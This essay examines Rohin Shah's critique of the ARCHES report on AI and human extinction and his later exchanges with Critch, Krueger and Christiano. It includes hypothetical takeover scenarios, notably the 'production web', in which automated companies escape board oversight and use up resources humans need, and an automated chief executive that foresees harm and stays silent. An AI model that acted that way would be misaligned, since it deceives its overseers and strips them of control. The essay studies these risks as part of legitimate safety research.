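# Rohin Shah's critique of the ARCHES report on AI and human extinction

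## What the ARCHES report argued

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger ask how technical AI research could lower the risk that AI causes human extinction. They review 29 research directions, from methods for inspecting the inside of a neural network to ways for several institutions to share control of one system, and explain how each might help and how it might backfire. Critch was then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, and Krueger was at Mila, a Montreal institute.

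Rohin Shah reviewed ARCHES in issue 103 of his *Alignment Newsletter* (2020). He started the newsletter, a weekly set of summaries and opinions on new research, in 2018 while he was a PhD student at Berkeley, according to the EA Forum's article *Alignment Newsletter*. He now leads a safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, according to FAR.AI's profile *Rohin Shah*. He liked much of ARCHES but doubted some of it, and in later issues he and Critch disagreed about where the main danger lies.

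Critch and Krueger define existential safety as preventing human extinction. They focus on extinction because survival is a fairly concrete outcome and nearly everyone agrees that it matters. The obvious alternative, AI that provably benefits humanity, has neither advantage. Researchers pursuing it would have to decide what benefiting humanity means, and people's preferences are vague, changeable and conflicting. The two goals do overlap, since a system that benefited everyone would presumably leave humanity able to avoid extinction. But researchers can work on survival without first deciding what a good future looks like. This narrower goal leaves out many bad futures, including one where people survive in permanent stagnation.

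Critch and Krueger use a rough calculation to explain why they focus on technology rather than natural threats such as asteroids. Nature has not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries. Laplace's rule of succession gives an event that has never occurred in *n* trials a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of occurring in the next one, which puts the risk of natural extinction in the next century at about 1 per cent. They conclude that if humanity does go extinct this century, people will very probably have caused it. This estimate covers only natural risk, and Critch and Krueger leave the size of the AI risk open. They write that their main purpose is not to show that AI is likely to cause extinction, and they decline to rank their 29 research directions. On his own page about ARCHES, Critch calls it "very far from an authoritative or final statement".

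In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, published later in 2020, Critch scored ten existing fields for their helpfulness to existential safety, from 1 out of 10 for preference learning (teaching a system what a person wants) to 8 for work on accountability. He called the scores entirely subjective. They are his own, so they don't show what the joint report argued.

### Prepotence and human fragility

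The central concept in ARCHES is prepotence. Critch and Krueger call an AI system or technology prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as significantly as everything humanity has done to it so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The transformation must also be unstoppable, meaning that no group of humans alive at the time could halt or reverse it, even if they all agreed that they should. Changing the character of the transformation does not count as stopping it, so people might still be able to steer a prepotent system somewhat. The definition also covers systems that become prepotent after their release.

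ARCHES deliberately uses "system" broadly, to include any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate or have the same builders. An economy of machine-run companies could be prepotent even if no single company was.

They name three capabilities, any one of which might be enough:

- Technological autonomy is the ability to outdo the combined efforts of the world's best scientists and engineers at independent research. Such a system could build prepotent systems, or its own industrial expansion could overwhelm people much as human industry has overwhelmed other animals.
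- Replication speed means copying itself and using up resources faster than civilisation can respond. The comparison is with a virus, which can kill a large animal without being more intelligent than the animal in any ordinary sense. It only has to get past the immune system.
- Social acumen is skill at manipulating nations into ceding control of their resources. The precedent they offer is the Holocaust, which one man's speech and writing did much to bring about.

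These arguments that prepotence is possible in principle vary in strength. The virus example is strong because it shows a narrow ability defeating a far more complex opponent. The Holocaust example shows how much harm persuasion can do, but it doesn't meet the definition of prepotence, because other states stopped Nazi Germany by force.

Prepotent AI resembles two older concepts, transformative AI and superintelligence. Transformative AI, a term from the funder Open Philanthropy, corresponds roughly to the first condition alone, so prepotent AI is transformative AI that nobody can stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Critch and Krueger avoid building on that idea because a system could threaten human survival with far fewer abilities. They also think Bostrom's case that a superintelligence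 would be unstoppable relies on the assumption that it behaves roughly like a rational agent, which they would rather not assume. CHAI's announcement, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"* (2020), described prepotence as weaker than superintelligence and likely to arrive sooner. This is plausible for replication speed and social acumen. It is less clear for technological autonomy, because a machine that beats the whole scientific profession at research already comes close to meeting Bostrom's definition.

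A misaligned prepotent AI, or MPAI, is a prepotent AI whose deployment would make the Earth unsurvivable for humans. This use of "misaligned" is unusual because it refers to the outcome rather than to what the system is trying to do. Critch and Krueger define misalignment by human survival because they doubt that anyone can clearly define alignment with all of humanity, whereas almost everyone can agree that extinction is a failure. They also note a borderline case in which humanity could save itself at every step but never does. They set this case aside, though they allow that it may matter a great deal.

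Why expect a prepotent system to be unsurvivable? The answer is the human fragility argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans need a narrow set of physical conditions: oxygen, liquid water, tolerable temperature, pressure and radiation, complex digestible food, and air and water free of a long list of poisons. Machines can work on the seabed, in space and on Mars.
2. Most possible future states of the Earth would therefore kill us.
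3. A prepotent AI by definition changes the Earth on a global scale, and nobody can stop it.
4. So deploying one, without any effort to make it safe for humans, would probably produce an Earth on which humans cannot live.

Part of the argument's force comes from the number of ways to fail. Each route to extinction may be unlikely, yet the chance that at least one occurs can still be high. If, for illustration, there were twenty such conditions, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all twenty held would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, however, because builders who succeeded in making a system protect human life would have protected all twenty conditions at once, while those who gave it no thought would have protected none.

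Critch and Krueger write that an arbitrarily generated prepotent AI would most likely be deadly, just as an arbitrarily generated planet would be, but that nobody builds AI systems by picking them at random. The danger depends on the "distribution" from which the technology comes, and that distribution depends on how much effort people put into coordinating on safety. If the whole field worked on preserving human life, that might be enough. They say that whether less care would be enough is beyond their scope, and they point to evidence on both sides. The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" implies that complex, tightly coupled systems should be expected to fail catastrophically. But researchers who study nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and air traffic control have found organisations that run dangerous technology for decades with very few accidents.

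The argument therefore shows only that if developers are careless and their AI is prepotent, human extinction will probably follow. How careless developers will be is a separate question, and Shah focused on it in his review.

### From one user to many

Critch and Krueger describe the relation between people and AI systems as delegation. They classify it by the number of humans and the number of AI systems, in that order, so "single/multi" delegation means one person delegating to several AI systems.

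In single/single delegation, Ana asks one AI assistant to book her a week by the sea. The difficulty is getting it to understand what she wants and to do it. In single/multi delegation, she uses three systems, for flights, hotels and spending. Each may do its own job well, but the hotel booking may still start on the wrong day. In multi/single delegation, Ana and three friends share one assistant. Two of them want mountains and one cannot afford the flights, so the assistant needs a way to weigh their wishes that all four will accept. In multi/multi delegation, each traveller has an assistant, and so do the airlines and hotels. Thousands of assistants hold rooms provisionally in case something better turns up, and the hotels' pricing systems treat the holds as real demand. Everybody pays more, even though every assistant did what its user asked.

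A "single" human in this scheme can also be a company or a government, if it is united enough to be treated as one. Most technical safety research up to 2020 had dealt with the single/single case, and the ARCHES list reflects that, with twelve of its 29 directions under single/single delegation and only four under multi/multi.

The usual name for the single/single problem is alignment. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Paul Christiano (2018) defined an aligned system as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this "intent alignment", a useful name because the definition covers motive but not competence. An assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is aligned in this sense if it believes they like apples. Critch distinguishes intent alignment from impact alignment, which requires the system to succeed.

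Neither notion matches the meaning of "misaligned" in MPAI. A system could faithfully try to do what its owner wants and still make the Earth unlivable, because the owner does not care about human survival or because the system makes a terrible mistake.

Critch and Krueger call alignment "the first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent AI safely into society, but they do not think it can be the last. Their reason is the multiplicity thesis, which holds that soon after one person can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will probably be incentives for more people to share control of it, for someone to replicate it, or both. They describe four ways this could happen. Outsiders will want a share of anything so consequential. The creators may disagree over what to do with the system, especially if they never quite expected to succeed and so never discussed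 it. The creators can also make money by selling copies. Rival groups that see what the system can do will try to build their own.

The thesis is only a claim about incentives, and it includes no date or assertion that the many resulting systems will be dangerous. To explain the danger, Critch and Krueger distinguish the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. They argue that research on the single/single problem should help researchers who later study the harder settings. But if a breakthrough leads companies to release many systems, each designed to serve its own customer, the world immediately has a multi/multi problem that nobody has designed for. Better single/single methods might also embolden competing developers to deploy sooner. Society ordinarily learns from premature releases, but it could not learn from one that caused human extinction.

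One scenario in ARCHES shows how this could produce an MPAI that nobody built. Group A runs a powerful system for managing machine learning projects, but the system lacks a crucial ability. Group B publishes an open-source algorithm that happens to supply it. Group A's system finds the algorithm, uses it and becomes prepotent. Neither group has tried to make the combination safe, so the fragility argument applies fully. Some people in both groups may even have foreseen this and continued because of their own incentives, as countries do with carbon emissions.

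### Would institutions cope?

Whether anyone needs to prepare for this in advance is a question that Critch and Krueger take up directly, and their answer anticipates much of the later dispute with Shah. It turns on governance, meaning the laws, regulation, institutions and agreements by which societies set and enforce rules for AI. (Critch defines it more briefly as identifying and enforcing norms for AI developers and for the systems themselves.)

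The optimistic view is that people with powerful, obedient AI systems will handle the remaining problems by non-technical means, either by agreeing never to build prepotent AI or by agreeing on how to keep it safe. If so, there is no pressing need to solve multi/multi delegation beforehand. There is some precedent for this. Scientists discovered in 1973 that CFCs, a family of industrial chemicals, damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol to ban their production. The engineers who set the internet's basic standards have worked without a formal hierarchy, by "rough consensus and running code".

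The pessimistic view is that people would struggle to coordinate their use of AI systems unless researchers had prepared technical solutions in advance. On 6 May 2010, for example, competing firms' trading algorithms interacted to cause the "flash crash" in financial markets. In the First World War, generals had machine guns and mustard gas before they had developed tactics suited to them.

None of these cases shows much on its own. They seem to differ in speed, since the ozone negotiators had fourteen years to deal with a slow-moving problem, while the flash crash was over in a day. Critch and Krueger explore the effect of speed with a thought experiment in which, ten years from now, half of all humans can think a thousand times faster than they do today. The result might be wonderful, with rapid progress in science and diplomacy, or it might be disastrous. If the industries that sped up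 most were the polluting ones, they could wreck the environment very quickly, and such rapid social change might tempt many groups to grab power by destructive means. The fast half would get through fourteen years' worth of thinking in about five days. They could negotiate at that speed among themselves, but the other half of humanity could not keep up, and the atmosphere would respond no faster than before. Critch and Krueger suggest that widespread single/single delegation could unsettle the world in a similar way.

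ARCHES does not say which view is right. It describes the most useful pessimism as "one that renders its own predictions invalid by preventing them". It argues, as a value judgement rather than a forecast, that it is wise to think in technical detail about multi/multi delegation before the world becomes unstable enough to need the answers. A reader can accept that and still expect institutions to do rather well. This claim is much weaker than the one behind Critch's later extinction stories, in which systems that serve their owners faithfully still destroy humanity together.

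Critch and Krueger propose several research directions as tools for governance, and they do not treat technical work as a substitute for it. The simplest tool is a system that runs only after several parties have each entered a password. Two institutions that are wary of each other could use it to veto each other's use of a dangerous technology. Critch and Krueger hope that sharing control would give rivals less reason to race, and that a committee would refuse gambles that one of its members might take alone. They acknowledge that institutions governing AI together could also collude against the public, come to share a delusion, or grow so dependent on one another that one's failure would make the others fail too.

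## Shah's case for intent alignment and ordinary governance

Shah's opinion of ARCHES, in issue 103 of the *Alignment Newsletter* (June 2020), is three short paragraphs long, two of them mostly praise. He loved the abstract and introduction for "their directness at actually stating what we want and care about". He was also a big fan of the single/multi analysis and of separating the prevention of extinction from building "provably beneficial" AI. His own example of why the separation helps was that people could simply agree never to build AI capable of causing extinction. He was happy overall with the 29 research directions, although some, which he didn't name, did not seem particularly useful to him.

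### Could an AI keep humans alive if it wanted to?

Shah's one substantial doubt was about the human fragility argument, which he called "a bit tricky" when applied to generally intelligent agents. On one reading, human survival is hard to secure because it takes many "bits" of knowledge and control. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If, for illustration, only one in a million possible future Earths would support human life, someone would have to supply about twenty bits to pick it out.

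Shah replied that a generally intelligent AI would already know how to keep humans alive. A system that can outdo the world's chemists knows what people breathe, and it should easily be able to keep humans around "if it wants". He compared this to how people make big changes to the environment but could easily preserve deer habitats if they wanted to. So the danger depends on what AI systems will be trying to do or, as Shah put it, on the "distribution" they come from. If developers build systems that try to do what humanity wants, "then we're probably fine".

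The deer example is only partly reassuring. It shows that people can keep other animals alive, but they have also wiped out many they could have saved, usually because they wanted the land for something else.

The point is also a weaker criticism of ARCHES than it first looks. Critch and Krueger had already said that the risk depends on the distribution of systems, and they had anticipated the argument that survival might be easy to maintain because suitable conditions have lasted as long as humanity has. Shah added that developers should direct their care at the systems' goals.

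His objection also does not apply to some prepotent systems. A machine that copies itself faster than people can respond may contain no information about human needs, just as a virus contains none about the needs of its host. Its builders would have to supply the twenty bits, and the fragility argument would apply in full. A system that was prepotent through its skill at manipulation is an intermediate case, because it would contain a lot of information about people but perhaps none about the atmosphere. Shah restricted his doubt to generally intelligent agents and noted in his summary that a prepotent system need not be one, so he can hardly have meant the objection to cover every case.

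He also conceded that if many AI systems each do what their users want, and those users have conflicts, the overall system looks more "random" in its goals and so more likely to end in extinction. For example, each of a thousand mining companies might know from its AI exactly how much pollution people can tolerate. But no single company controls the total, so nobody is in a position to act on that knowledge.

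"Random" may be too strong a word, though, because users who disagree about nearly everything else still want breathable air, which gives them a reason to set limits together. Three months later, Shah took up the governance question of whether they would manage to do so.

In his review, Shah explained the concept of prepotence without objecting to it or saying that it adds little. One could infer that the concept is less useful for generally intelligent systems, since one can know that nobody can stop a system without knowing what it will do. But one could also infer that it is useful, because much of Shah's optimism about AI rests on people noticing and correcting mistakes, and a prepotent system is by definition one whose effects they can no longer undo.

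### Weighing the two problems

In issue 118 of the *Alignment Newsletter*, from September 2020, Shah discussed an essay by the governance researcher Allan Dafoe alongside an interview about ARCHES that Critch had given to the podcast of the Future of Life Institute (2020), a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Dafoe argued that AI would spread through society as a general-purpose technology and create structural risks, which arise from the interactions of many actors when no single actor is at fault. His examples included nuclear instability, authoritarianism and competition that erodes human values.

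Shah thought both pieces expressed an increasingly common view that the world will contain many specialised AI systems rather than one dominant agent, and that people should concentrate on the problems such a world will have beyond intent alignment. He asked whether someone with technical computer science skills should follow this advice or work on intent alignment. He judged this by importance, neglectedness, tractability and personal fit, four standard criteria in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

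In assessing the importance of intent alignment, Shah estimated a 10 per cent chance that its failure would cause an existential catastrophe if longtermists did nothing about it. Longtermists are people who give great weight to how present actions affect the distant future. He noted that other people's estimates ranged from below 1 per cent to 80 per cent, although these usually weren't conditional on longtermists doing nothing.

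The number comes from an August 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, in which he gave an "extremely rough" 90 per cent chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against humans. He was counting only systems that pursue goals other than ours. He also briefly mentioned that people might slowly hand power to systems that do things better than they can, until the systems run the whole economy and humans have little say in it. This could happen without any system deceiving anyone. Critch later centred his case on roughly this kind of danger, which Shah's 10 per cent leaves out.

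Shah set out his reasons in issue 80 of the *Alignment Newsletter*. He expected AI to improve gradually, so that problems would appear in weaker systems before they could be fatal, and he expected researchers to fix them properly because nobody wants to build unaligned AI. He knew that other people expected superficial patches instead, and said he didn't know why their intuitions differed from his. If AI improved in one sudden jump, several of his reasons would become weak. He put the chance of doom in that case at 70 per cent, though he was much less certain of this figure than of his others. For the total chance of doom to stay at 10 per cent, the chance of a sudden jump can be no higher than one in seven, even if gradual progress carried no risk.

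He was also less worried than most researchers about developers racing one another. In his view, going a little faster would give a developer a little more control over the future, but would also slightly raise the chance that everyone died, including the developer. He therefore thought caution was the Nash equilibrium, meaning that no developer could do better by changing its behaviour alone. He said he would worry more if developers disagreed about whether the risk was real, or if racing brought a much bigger advantage.

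This result also depends on how much each developer minds losing. Suppose two developers have equal chances of winning, and one could raise its chance from 50 to 60 per cent by racing, but this would add a 2 per cent risk of extinction. It values its own victory at 1 and extinction at 0. If it values its rival's victory at 0.9, not racing has an expected value of 0.95 and racing about 0.94, so it does not race. If it values its rival's victory at only 0.2, the expected values are 0.60 and about 0.67, so it races. Shah's conclusion is reasonable for developers who broadly trust one another, but much less so for hostile governments. In a comment under the same issue, he wrote that talking to governance researchers had made him less optimistic about races, though he was still broadly optimistic.

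Shah found it harder to put a number on structural risks and the multi-agent dangers that Critch described. The arguments seemed "reasonably compelling", and he was inclined to give these dangers a similar probability of causing an existential catastrophe. Two independent risks of 10 per cent would together make about 19 per cent. Critch, by contrast, thought extinction far more likely to come from effects unique to the multi/multi setting. He was also talking about literal extinction, whereas Shah's estimate was for existential catastrophe, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

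On neglectedness, Shah judged that EA was putting far more effort into intent alignment than into governance and multi-agent problems, "perhaps a difference of 1-2 orders of magnitude". The gap was even wider among people with technical skills. He had already allowed for work outside EA when estimating the probabilities, so including governments' efforts here would count them twice.

Shah thought tractability favoured work on intent alignment. Dafoe had argued that governance research should grow into a "metropolis" with close links to computer science, social science and policymaking, because nobody yet knew which expertise would be needed. Shah agreed, and concluded that solving the whole problem would take a lot of work. He saw intent alignment as a single technical problem with much less uncertainty, so he expected the same amount of work to achieve more there. But he also thought structural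 risks might be solved largely by getting well-informed people into the right positions, and creating prestigious experts seemed easier to him than solving a technical problem that mostly lies in the future.

Shah did not calculate how much more tractable alignment would have to be to make up for the crowding, but his figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose that effort *E* on a problem achieves *I* × *T* × log *E*, where *I* is the problem's importance and *T* its tractability. Each doubling of effort then achieves as much as the one before, and the next unit of effort achieves *I* × *T* / *E*. If the two problems are equally important and alignment already receives 10 to 100 times the effort, alignment must be 10 to 100 times more tractable for the next unit of effort to achieve as much there as on the other problem.

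That is a demanding standard, but it depends on how quickly returns diminish. If progress grew with the square root of effort instead, alignment would need to be only about 3 to 10 times more tractable. The neglected field's advantage would shrink further if a new field achieves little until it has enough people, as in the metropolis argument. But if Critch were right that multi-agent dangers are, say, five times as important, each of these thresholds would be five times higher.

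Shah was "pretty uncertain" which area he would recommend to someone with technical skills who was equally suited to both. He must have thought alignment much more tractable, since otherwise the difference in neglectedness would have decided the question. For people with more general skills, he was more inclined to recommend AI governance, and he noted that Critch agreed. In 2020, then, Shah defended intent alignment as a reasonable choice for technical researchers but did not argue that everybody should make it.

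### Can governance be left to governments?

Shah found Critch's argument less persuasive because "we do have governance, regulations, national security etc.", which would already be trying to reduce multi-agent dangers, especially any that could plausibly cause extinction. He also suspected that Critch expected more from technical solutions to these problems than he did. Shah thought humanity had dealt with such problems in the past through governance and regulation, without relying much on technical research, and he expected that to continue.

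The optimistic examples in ARCHES support the first of these claims better than the second. Governments banned CFCs because scientists had discovered the damage they caused, and the internet's engineers settle standards largely by writing and testing software. In both cases, technical work and governance were hard to separate. Shah could fairly answer that this was ordinary science and engineering that somebody would have done anyway, and that neither case required a field devoted to preventing extinction.

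Shah's wording commits him only to the claim that there will be attempts to reduce the danger, but his lower estimate of the risk also depends on those attempts being fairly successful.

A co-author of ARCHES challenged Shah on this in the comments under issue 118. It must have been Krueger, because the comment disagrees with Critch by name. Krueger doubted that institutions would keep up with rapid technological progress and suggested that they might already be falling behind. Shah replied that, at least in the United States, institutions provide roads, water and electricity, teach children to read, have avoided nuclear war, and make it possible to trust strangers. He called deepfakes and facial recognition "small potatoes" by comparison.

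The list is a fair reminder of how much institutions do, but most of it doesn't address Krueger's worry about speed. Countries built their water systems and schools over many decades and could learn from failures along the way. Avoiding nuclear war is a better example because it involves a new technology and rival powers with a lot to lose. But it is only one case, and a single failure could have been catastrophic.

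Krueger's counterexample was climate change, where he thought governance, regulation and national security were all failing. It resembles what Critch had in mind, since emissions come from millions of decisions and no one actor is to blame for the total. Shah accepted it as "overall a point against my position", though probably not as strong a point as Krueger believed. He didn't explain why, but one possible reason is that he expected institutions to work hardest against dangers that could plausibly cause extinction, and most governments have not seen climate change as one.

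Krueger also raised a more extreme version of the ARCHES thought experiment about people suddenly thinking faster, in which everyone wakes up tomorrow a million times smarter. Shah roughly agreed with Krueger's prediction for such a world but did not find it persuasive, because nearly all his reasons for optimism assume there will be no huge discontinuity. He added that they don't assume technology will keep advancing only at its present pace. His reply leaves out an important middle case, in which AI improves without any sudden jump but still much faster than legislatures and treaties can adapt.

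Krueger agreed with Shah, rather than with his co-author Critch, about commercial incentives. Critch expected them to take care of single/single alignment, but Krueger thought they would not solve it "well-enough, soon enough". Shah replied that his 10 per cent came from exactly this concern, and that it might be a large part of the reason he focused on intent alignment while Critch would focus on the multi/multi setting. Critch and Krueger therefore did not share a single position on ARCHES's subject. Krueger was worried about both problems, and thought Shah was too hopeful about institutions and Critch too hopeful about companies.

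Krueger held on to both worries. In a later comment on the EA Forum, he wrote that the AI safety community had made predictable mistakes by "ignoring structural causes of risk", such as being too optimistic that companies would put safety ahead of competitiveness. He argued that foreseeing these problems would not be enough to prevent them, because they result from social dilemmas, in which each party has reason to do something that leaves everyone worse off. He also called it a fallacy to reason that if a problem is real, other people will address it. Shah's 2020 argument was more careful than that, since he lowered his estimate of the risk because of existing institutions but still considered it serious, though his argument does depend on other people acting in time.

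Commenting on Critch's November 2020 scoring of research areas, Shah wrote that their core disagreement seemed to be about the relative importance of the risks. Critch appeared to think that existing incentives were strong enough to deal with preference learning and robustness (making systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions), and that governance would be much harder. Shah disagreed with at least that ranking.

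Shah then suggested that he and Critch might not disagree about incentives at all. He had put the risk from intent alignment as low as 10 per cent mainly because the incentives to solve it were already strong, and Critch's view could be consistent with that figure. This fits what Shah had told Krueger in September, since incentives can remove most of a risk and still leave a tenth of it. If he and Critch did agree on that much, Shah wrote, they mainly disagreed about whether the "default" governance solutions would be enough to handle AI risk, and he was "a lot more optimistic" that they would be.

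## Critch's case that aligned systems can still fail together

Critch doubts the default solutions partly because companies focus on what customers pay them to do. A company that sells an AI assistant loses business if the assistant ignores its users' wishes, so it has a strong reason to work on single/single alignment. It has much less reason to worry about harm that its product causes only in combination with other companies' products. In the 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, Critch named such externalities (costs that fall on people outside a deal) as the most likely source of existential risk. He also discussed diffusion of responsibility, where so many parties contribute to a problem that none of them takes charge of it.

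A disputed medical bill is a small-scale example of this pattern. The hospital's billing software and the insurer's claims software may each do exactly what their owners want, but the patient can still spend months on the phone because neither the hospital nor the insurer earns anything by resolving the dispute.

### Research that prepares the way for rules

Shah thought this was largely a job for lawmakers. When Critch scored research areas in November 2020, he wrote that computer scientists could help by anticipating, legitimising and fulfilling "governance demands", his term for social and political pressure on AI to have or avoid some effect on society. Such a demand might be that AI should treat people fairly, or that it should not cause human extinction.

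Legislators rarely require something that companies can plausibly call impossible. A company can dismiss a demand as unreasonable if the necessary algorithm is ten years of research away, but less easily if the algorithm is only a year away or already exists. Critch therefore urged researchers to guess which demands will arise over the next 10 to 30 years and to start publishing solutions. He warned them not to exaggerate how complete the solutions were.

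However, some useful rules need no new research. Koen Holtman, who used to work for a medical equipment maker, pointed out in the comments that such companies must already document every step of development and submit to audits, and that a regulator can keep their products off the market. Governments could impose the same rules on AI companies now.

Critch's scores for helpfulness to existential safety reflect his interest in governance. He gave 8 out of 10 to accountability and to interpretability, which tries to make a system's reasoning understandable to people. One reason was that rival nations might agree on treaties more easily if they could understand each other's systems. Computational social choice, which studies algorithms for combining many people's preferences into a group decision, got 7. Critch expected that once companies could align powerful systems with individual users,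 they would sell them widely. Events would then move too fast for people to monitor, so people would need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account. He thought it a terrible idea to leave this problem to future AI systems, because people would then be less able to check the answers.

Although Critch worried about interacting systems, he gave only a 2 to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several systems learn by trial and error while interacting. He expected companies to use the research mainly to deploy fleets of machines, and he feared that even work on cooperation might help machines cooperate against people's interests. He gave the field a 6 for what it could teach a researcher about how hard such systems are to control.

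Critch gave preference learning and robustness scores of 1 each. He assumed that companies release a product once it is reliable enough, so progress in these fields would mostly lead to earlier releases and leave less time to negotiate treaties. Christiano suggested that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, in which case better methods would also make the released systems more reliable. He added that Critch had left out the most direct benefit of alignment research, which is that systems are less likely to do things nobody wants if developers can control what those systems are trying to do. Critch replied that reliability dominates release decisions so strongly that he could treat it as the only factor. Neither offered data on how companies decide.

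Shah criticised the two low scores on Critch's own terms. Most governance demands, he wrote, will be for some property that people describe in ordinary, vague language, such as fairness. To meet such a demand, a developer has to turn the description into a training signal and then make sure the system behaves accordingly in unfamiliar situations. The first task is very close to preference learning and the second is robustness. He expected that within a decade the two together could ensure that language systems almost never trick people into thinking they are human. This is a good argument against putting the two fields last, unless companies would do all the necessary work anyway.

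### The production web

The November post contained no concrete story of extinction. Critch supplied several on 31 March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, with input from Thomas Krendl Gilbert. A RAAP is a process that tends to continue regardless of which agents carry out its steps. Critch's everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that friend alone.

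His main example of a dangerous RAAP is competitive pressure to produce. In the "production web" it leads to extinction as follows:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management software, and managers find that it can do almost all their work, even some of the handling of conflicts among staff.
2. Companies that don't adopt the software fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives.
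3. The most automated companies negotiate fastest and increasingly trade with one another. Those in materials, construction, property and utilities, together with robotic manufacturers, form a web that needs nothing from companies outside it. One of them develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines replace all the human workers at most of these companies.
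4. People receive a flood of cheap goods. The companies stop using human-run banks, which are too slow, and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail. Competition law is little help because it looks for harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well.
5. Even the companies' own board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down.
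6. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details, but humanity dies out each time. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules or decline. These variations explain the concept well, but they can't show that competition is this robust, because Critch chose all the endings. One commenter who admired the post noted that companies in the stories always make the most efficient change, whereas large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel.

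Critch described two kinds of intervention, giving every agent a strong preference against human extinction and reducing competitive pressure. He called both valuable and "arguably necessary", and didn't present his case as an argument against working on individual systems. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he again described industries automating one after another until they can sustain an economy without humans, which he now called "industrial dehumanization".

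### Are the companies aligned?

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the management software in these stories is misaligned in the usual sense, because it doesn't pursue its owners' goals. If so, the stories show only that alignment matters. Christiano agreed and asked how the goal of benefiting shareholders could disappear if every machine involved had it. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, join the web and produce efficiently, but would then spend the proceeds on what its shareholders wanted. If oxygen ran short, its systems would work as hard to secure oxygen as they did to secure electricity. Long before that, an aligned chief executive would have explained to the board what was happening.

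In reply, Critch described a decision that was missing from the original story. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly so that the directors can correct its course. The directors then see that these meetings are making the company slow and uncompetitive, so they tell it to act without them, even if it warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none manages to strike a bargain, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Eventually no company has board oversight, although each board had a sensible reason for giving it up.

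This is more persuasive than the story itself because real directors could face this choice. Christiano still thought the system was misaligned. For him, a machine that keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting from what they really want is a central example of the problem alignment research tries to solve.

If intent alignment means trying to do what the owner wants, whether the automated chief executive is aligned depends on what it knows. If it foresees that the company will help to destroy the air its directors breathe and says nothing, it is plainly misaligned. But if it fails to foresee this, or if it warns the directors and they carry on because their rivals won't stop, it has behaved like an honest employee, and the problem is a failure of coordination between the boards. Critch's original story fits Christiano's reading better. It describes the companies' true objectives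 as opaque networks of parameters that early training had tuned for productive business practices, and Critch accepted the word "misaligned" for such firms.

Critch saw alignment as a matter of degree, not something a system either has or lacks. Research can improve it but never make it perfect, and competition can erode it again. He thought it unsafe to treat a number very close to 1 as if it were exactly 1. His example was that 1 raised to the millionth power is 1, whereas 0.9999 raised to the millionth power "very much isn't" (it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). In November 2020 he had done a similar calculation in reverse, finding that to be 55 per cent sure that a million operations will all be safe, one must be about 99.99994 per cent sure of each.

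If these numbers stand for the chance of survival, both calculations assume that the operations fail independently of one another and that any single failure is fatal. Neither assumption fits an economy well. With a failure rate of one in 10,000, a million decisions produce about a hundred failures, and if most of those are bad investments or faulty products, people can correct them. Copies of the same system would also tend to fail together, which makes a perfect record much more likely, but any failure would be widespread. The example is a good reason not to round up to 1, but it doesn't show that nearly aligned systems would almost certainly kill everyone.

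Kosoy also suggested that alignment might solve the bargaining problem by itself. People could ask their aligned systems to design more cooperative successors, and the systems would have an incentive to become more cooperative if they thought others might do the same. Critch had considered a similar idea in the discussion of his November post. He preferred to build systems that fit into society from the start and behave in ways outsiders can see are fair and beneficial, rather than release unsuitable ones and hope they would improve themselves. He believed this was necessary to bring existential risk below about 3 per cent or 1 per cent.

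### The price of keeping human values

Critch feared that machines with no aim except acquiring more resources would outcompete those that also used some for human purposes. Christiano's other main objection was that this would happen far too slowly to matter. He calculated that if the average owner saves 99 per cent of income and he saves only 95 per cent, his share of the world's wealth will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

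His own figures give a smaller loss than that. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, his wealth grows by 10,000 to the power of 0.95/0.99, or about 6,900-fold, while average wealth grows 10,000-fold. His share falls to about 0.69 of what it was, and the economy would have to grow nearly 30 million-fold to halve it. This strengthens his argument, because even someone who spends five times as much of their income as the average owner keeps most of their influence through enormous growth.

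Critch agreed that keeping humans alive costs little in the long run, but he worried that companies could gain an early advantage by ignoring human values and so moving faster. The savings example leaves this out because careful and careless owners earn the same return in it. If regular meetings with the board made a careful owner's wealth grow at four-fifths of the average rate, then after the same 10,000-fold growth in average wealth, that owner's share would be only about 16 per cent of its original size. Slower growth can therefore shrink an owner's share far more than a few percentage points of extra spending, but neither Christiano nor Critch had evidence of how much slower careful owners would grow.

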